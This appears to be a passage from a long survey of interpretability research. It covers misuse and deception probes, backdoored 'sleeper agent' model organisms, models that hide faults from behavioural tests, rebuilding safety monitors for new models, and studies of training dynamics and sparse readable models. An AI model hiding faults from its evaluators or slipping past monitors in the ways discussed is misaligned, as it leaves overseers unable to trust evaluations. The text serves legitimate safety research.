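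The facts partly support both readings. Ordinary testing did miss the problem, but that doesn't show an internal check would have caught it. A probe for flattery requires labelled examples of flattery, and anyone who had thought to collect them could also have written an ordinary test. The case for internal checks is stronger when a model hides a problem from the tests people do write. Potts himself expects behavioural tests to break down as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Sonnet 4.5's score of zero, a few weeks after he wrote that, was an early example of such a breakdown.

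### How far to trust what a tool finds

If models hide certain faults, researchers have few natural examples for testing their tools. They therefore use model organisms, like the sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They usually make these by training a finished model a little more on data about only the fault. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this makes the fault unrealistically easy to find.

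They gave harmless quirks to two models with about a billion weights each. Some versions stated false facts about baking cakes, some favored Italian food and some brought up submarines in any discussion of the military. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages. They made another 96 models by distillation, training a clean model of the other design on the answers of one with the quirk.

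One of the tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led an investigator to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the 61 directly trained models, excluding some whose behaviour gave the quirk away. The figure was 10.8% for the models trained by the realistic method and 16.3% for the distilled models. The other training methods ranked differently depending on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Diluting the training data with unrelated material lowered the oracle's accuracy in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others, although earlier work had found that dilution reliably hid quirks.

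So a tool's success on one model organism is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, let alone on a fault that arose naturally. The tools also did best when they could compare a model with a version from before it had the quirk, but auditors of a real model often have no suitable version to use. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test probes, and they used their tools for the harder task of finding a quirk without a description of it. Their models were also too small for anything like real deception.

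Their results cast more doubt on the sleeper agent experiment than on the Gemini one. An attack request is a property of the input, and experts can collect thousands of real or realistic examples without altering the model. Nobody has a comparable collection of prompts on which a leading model is secretly deceptive. The evidence for misuse probes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for deception probes, although both use the same technique.

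In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that claims about a model's internals would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures to count as an assessment of the model. Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. If a particular neuron leads it to choose the masculine form, and every doctor in the test data is a man, researchers can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. They need sentences in which the doctor is a woman or the man is not a doctor.

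MacDiarmid and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they gave the sleeper agent questions about other subjects along with the year 2024. Long prompts served as the same check for Gemini, and the linear probe failed it. Lee and colleagues' three conditions are demanding, but none requires a claim about one model to hold for its successor. A monitor could therefore meet all three and still be of no use once the company retires the model.

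### Rebuilding the monitor for the next model

When a company replaces its model, it has to rebuild some parts of a monitor and can keep others.

| Part | What happens with a new model |
|---|---|
| Labelled requests | Stay valid, but need additions for new abilities and new kinds of input |
| Probe design | Serves as a starting point for new comparisons |
| Layer and trained weights | Start again from the new model's activations |
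| Threshold | Choose again, because the scores have a new scale |
| Tests on unusual inputs | Run again in full |

The labelled requests are probably the most valuable part, since they take expert time and don't depend on any model's internals. Retraining takes fewer resources, at least on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues needed 22 times the resources to train on long prompts as well, so they looked for a design that could be trained on short ones alone.

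The choice of design also mattered more than luck in training. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starts. Picking the run that did best on the validation data, instead of a typical one, usually lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points. Moving from the simplest design to the best lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, now automates part of the search for designs. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between a standard attention probe and the best possible result. But the best design may vary. The standard attention probe did very well on public datasets where the test inputs resembled the training inputs.

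Fable 5.2's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. The drop could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or a change in what people ask. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old, but no one can confirm this from the number of blocks. A company can check by running the same labelled requests through both versions, if it kept the requests and can still run the old model.

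## Studying training, or building readable models, instead

Rebuilding a monitor for each new model makes sense for a company that wants to catch misuse. Researchers who want knowledge that outlasts a model have proposed two other approaches. One is to study how training produces a model's internal structure, because the same process may produce similar structure in the next model. The other is to train models to be readable from the start.

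### The argument from evolution

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) criticizes researchers who look only at finished models. Without a model's training history, she argues, it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. She illustrates this with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought that the host bird was honoured to find the egg and raised the chick out of Christian hospitality. Darwin's work on such birds suggested that the host is simply tricked.

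Saphra borrows several ideas from evolutionary biology. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning it mattered early in training but no longer does, or it may be a side effect that never mattered. Some structures may depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on simpler light sensing, and others may compete with each other.

Ablation can't always separate these possibilities. Removing part of a network puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so it may break down even if that part played no role in its usual strategy. Saphra's remedy, which takes little effort, is for researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and see whether their explanation still makes sense.

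Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, turned this advice into a research programme in 2026. They reason that an account of the training process, unlike an account of one finished model, applies to any model the process produces. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict, intervene in and design training.

Developers can already predict the loss of a large training run by fitting a curve to smaller runs and extending it. But nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize. Intervention means changing a run that is going wrong, for instance by adjusting the data mix when a bias starts to appear.

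Design is the hardest of the three. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in labour statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues report that no existing training method achieves the goal. They also warn that these abilities are only signs of understanding, since a fitted curve can predict a result without explaining it.

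### Neurons that respond to one class

Biderman and colleagues' clearest warning against ignoring training comes from image classifiers. Some neurons in these networks respond mainly to one class, such as one breed of dog. They looked like a key to the network because anyone could label them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They gave each neuron a score:

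selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)

Here m_top is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on spaniels and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to spaniels scores 1.

Leavitt and Morcos then added the average selectivity to the loss, so that training pushed it down or up while the network learned to classify images. These are the results of pushing it down:

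| Network | Training images | Selectivity divided by | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | 20 | About −2 points |
| Similar to VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 5 | About −0.5 points |

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons as damaging to performance, but the table doesn't fully support that claim, because only ResNet18 improved with less selectivity. The safer conclusion is that networks learn more selectivity than they need.

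Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity in the network ResNet-50 through 90 passes over its training images. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and fell back over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start made the network less accurate for as long as the penalty lasted. The same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass.

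Selective neurons therefore seem to help at the very beginning of training and then persist. The team suspects that they provide a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear, but doesn't know how that shortcut helps later learning. The early boost isn't essential, since a network slowly recovered once the researchers lifted the penalty.

The two studies seem to conflict, because Leavitt and Morcos also penalized selectivity from the start and got a more accurate ResNet18. The strength of the penalty probably explains most of the difference. The penalty strength that gave ResNet18 its best accuracy had little effect on ResNet-50, and only stronger penalties did harm.

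Post-hoc work had already exposed the mistake. Morcos and others found, by ablating neurons in finished networks, that the most selective ones mattered little. The training study explained why those neurons were there at all, though its explanation has limits. In ResNet-50's last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout training. A neuron can also have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. A curve detector, for example, responds to curves in pictures of many different things, so these results aren't evidence against it.

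### Delaying syntax in BERT

Researchers had known since 2019 that some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs those heads to learn grammar. Among finished models trained from different seeds, those with more of this syntactic attention were no better at language, which suggested that BERT might not need the heads.

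The team trained BERT from scratch with three seeds. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention appeared suddenly at the start of the drop. Soon afterwards, the models' scores jumped on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

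To find out whether the first change led to the second, Chen and colleagues altered the loss:

loss = word-prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows the averages after 100,000 steps. The team trained each model further on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
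|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was discouraged throughout training, the model's grammar never suddenly improved. This is much better evidence of a causal link than comparing finished models. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammar, which is a little strong, since the model still scored 0.67 on grammar, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They accept that the model eventually represents some of what it lost in other ways. The penalty also reduces attention to words that are often informative for other reasons, so some of the damage may have little to do with syntax.

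The last row of the table was a surprise. When the researchers penalized syntactic attention, the models developed another strategy at around 6,000 steps, which seems to compete with syntactic attention. Removing the penalty before then gave slightly better models, though the benefit was no longer significant in longer runs. Removing it during the change gave the worst models. When the researchers removed it after the change, the burst of syntactic attention never came.

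Saphra's essay had predicted the two kinds of relationship found here, dependence and competition. But the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Saphra co-wrote the BERT study and the position paper, and Leavitt worked on the BERT study and both studies of selective neurons. Biderman and colleagues can also cite work by others, including the finding that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

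### Training on invented biographies

Training on ordinary web text has a drawback for this kind of research, because nobody knows exactly what the text contains. If a model correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography, or the same question may have been in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a six-sentence biography that gave a birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work.

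They trained a small GPT-2-style model on all the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it on the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Larger models and more passes over the data hardly helped. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

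The researchers used probes to try to predict a person's employer from the model's activations just after the name, before any of the facts. The probes failed almost completely on the model that had read one biography per person, but succeeded 99.9% of the time on the model that had read five. The first model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts, as in "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name didn't help it recall the employer.

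The advice to rewrite important training text in several ways depends on the type of model, but not on any particular set of weights. Models built like BERT failed the test even when trained on varied biographies, except when the answer was a single word or a few independent words, such as a date.

Whether such small experiments predict anything about large models is a separate matter, and Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, tested it. Artificial tasks had suggested that models with under 100 million weights improve if each token's vector h_t also receives a learned mixture of nearby vectors:

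new h_t = h_t + w_0⊙h_t + w_1⊙h_(t−1) + w_2⊙h_(t−2) + w_3⊙h_(t−3)

Allen-Zhu calls this a Canon layer. It passes information directly to the next few positions, which transformers otherwise do through attention. Results on the artificial tasks also suggested that a simple recurrent design with Canon layers would do as well as a more elaborate one.

Allen-Zhu first trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and found almost no differences between designs. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and this time the predictions largely held. In all four settings, the worst transformer with Canon layers averaged higher on 13 benchmarks than the best one without them, and the two recurrent designs scored within 0.3 points of each other.

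This is an impressive result for experiments that cost 100 to 1,000 times less per run. But the predictions were about which design scores higher, so they reveal little about what the models compute inside. Some predictions also remain untested. In the artificial tasks, designs differed in how well they combined several facts, but no model in the large study could reliably combine even two, so the scores were too close to guessing to rank the designs.

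### Models with almost no connections

The other proposal is to make the finished model easier to read. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as restricting which features can be active or which positions a head can attend to. The best-known recent example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

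The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the text attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark. This is a far more complete account than anyone has given of the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

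A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, which suggested that long lists would make it fail. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, so the readable model helped researchers predict a mistake in models they couldn't read.

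Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of their showcase circuits took about a day of work, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes the approach further and offers individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights.

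Gao and colleagues try to avoid the cost by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on colons in code, showed a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. Like an SAE, a bridge fits only the model it was trained on, so it would need to be replaced when that model is.

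### Whether the original objection still applies

Findings about training can also expire, because training methods change. Chen and colleagues' results come from BERT, which is trained on a different task from today's chatbots. Ranadive and colleagues tested only image classifiers and note that their findings may not apply to language. Allen-Zhu measured models before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so those results don't cover the later stages that shape a chatbot's behaviour. The length of training also matters, since the benefits of Canon layers were almost invisible at 100 billion tokens.

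Finding a circuit in a readable model may not add lasting understanding either. "Channel 985 detects quotation marks" is a fact about one network, like the neuron labels in InceptionV1. The general pattern might last, and Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and ordinary models share such patterns at every size. Their bracket experiment is encouraging, but it is only one case in small models.

Few models with saved checkpoints are available for studying training, which is also a limitation. In 2023, Saphra recommended three collections: MultiBERTs, Pythia and Mistral (a university project, not the company). In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still used a Pythia model with 70 million weights as its ordinary model for comparison. Tigges and colleagues could follow the name circuit through training only because Pythia's developers had saved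 so many checkpoints.

Training new models is expensive. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-weight runs cost about $100,000 and was still far below the scale of the leading models. Chen and colleagues' table required twelve runs, with three seeds for each of four versions of BERT, which would cost about $1.2 million at Allen-Zhu's scale. Allen-Zhu couldn't afford to repeat seeds and varied the learning rate instead, which gives some idea of how stable the results are but doesn't directly measure the effect of chance.

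Published models often come without something a researcher needs. Chen and colleagues had no access to BERT's original training data, so they used a later copy of Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu wanted to compare models with Nvidia's, but Nvidia's checkpoints weren't available, so the comparison relies on scores Nvidia reported. For closed models such as Claude, outsiders don't even have the final weights, let alone earlier checkpoints or a version trained from a different random seed.

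Staff at AI companies are much better placed than outsiders to study training, and Anthropic already monitors activations while its models train. If studying training does yield lasting knowledge, most outsiders will have to work with small models and hope that their findings apply to large ones, as circuit researchers have hoped with GPT-2.

Biderman and colleagues answer a related objection, that networks are too complex and training too random for any theory. They expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited in scope, but point out that genetics and thermodynamics also make useful predictions about random processes. This is a fair reply to the claim that theory is impossible, but it doesn't help researchers who lack the training checkpoints.

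### Questions about the finished model

Saphra doesn't claim that every finding requires studying how a model developed. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood before they knew about evolution. Similarly, researchers can show from the finished model alone that a neuron responds to some property or that a layer contains some information. She also accepts that observing training isn't enough to support causal claims, which require experiments. Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment when they altered the loss.

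The concession applies to much of what people want from interpretability. For example, developers can test a probe for harmful requests without knowing how the model came to represent such requests. Biderman and colleagues likewise accept that companies often need quick fixes and safeguards, and want research on training to supplement them.

Research on training also relies on post-hoc methods, because someone has to work out what to look for in a model before anyone can study when it appears. Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention with a technique that Clark and colleagues had developed on a finished BERT. Allen-Zhu and Li needed probes to explain why varied biographies helped, and Ranadive and colleagues ablated neurons at successive checkpoints.
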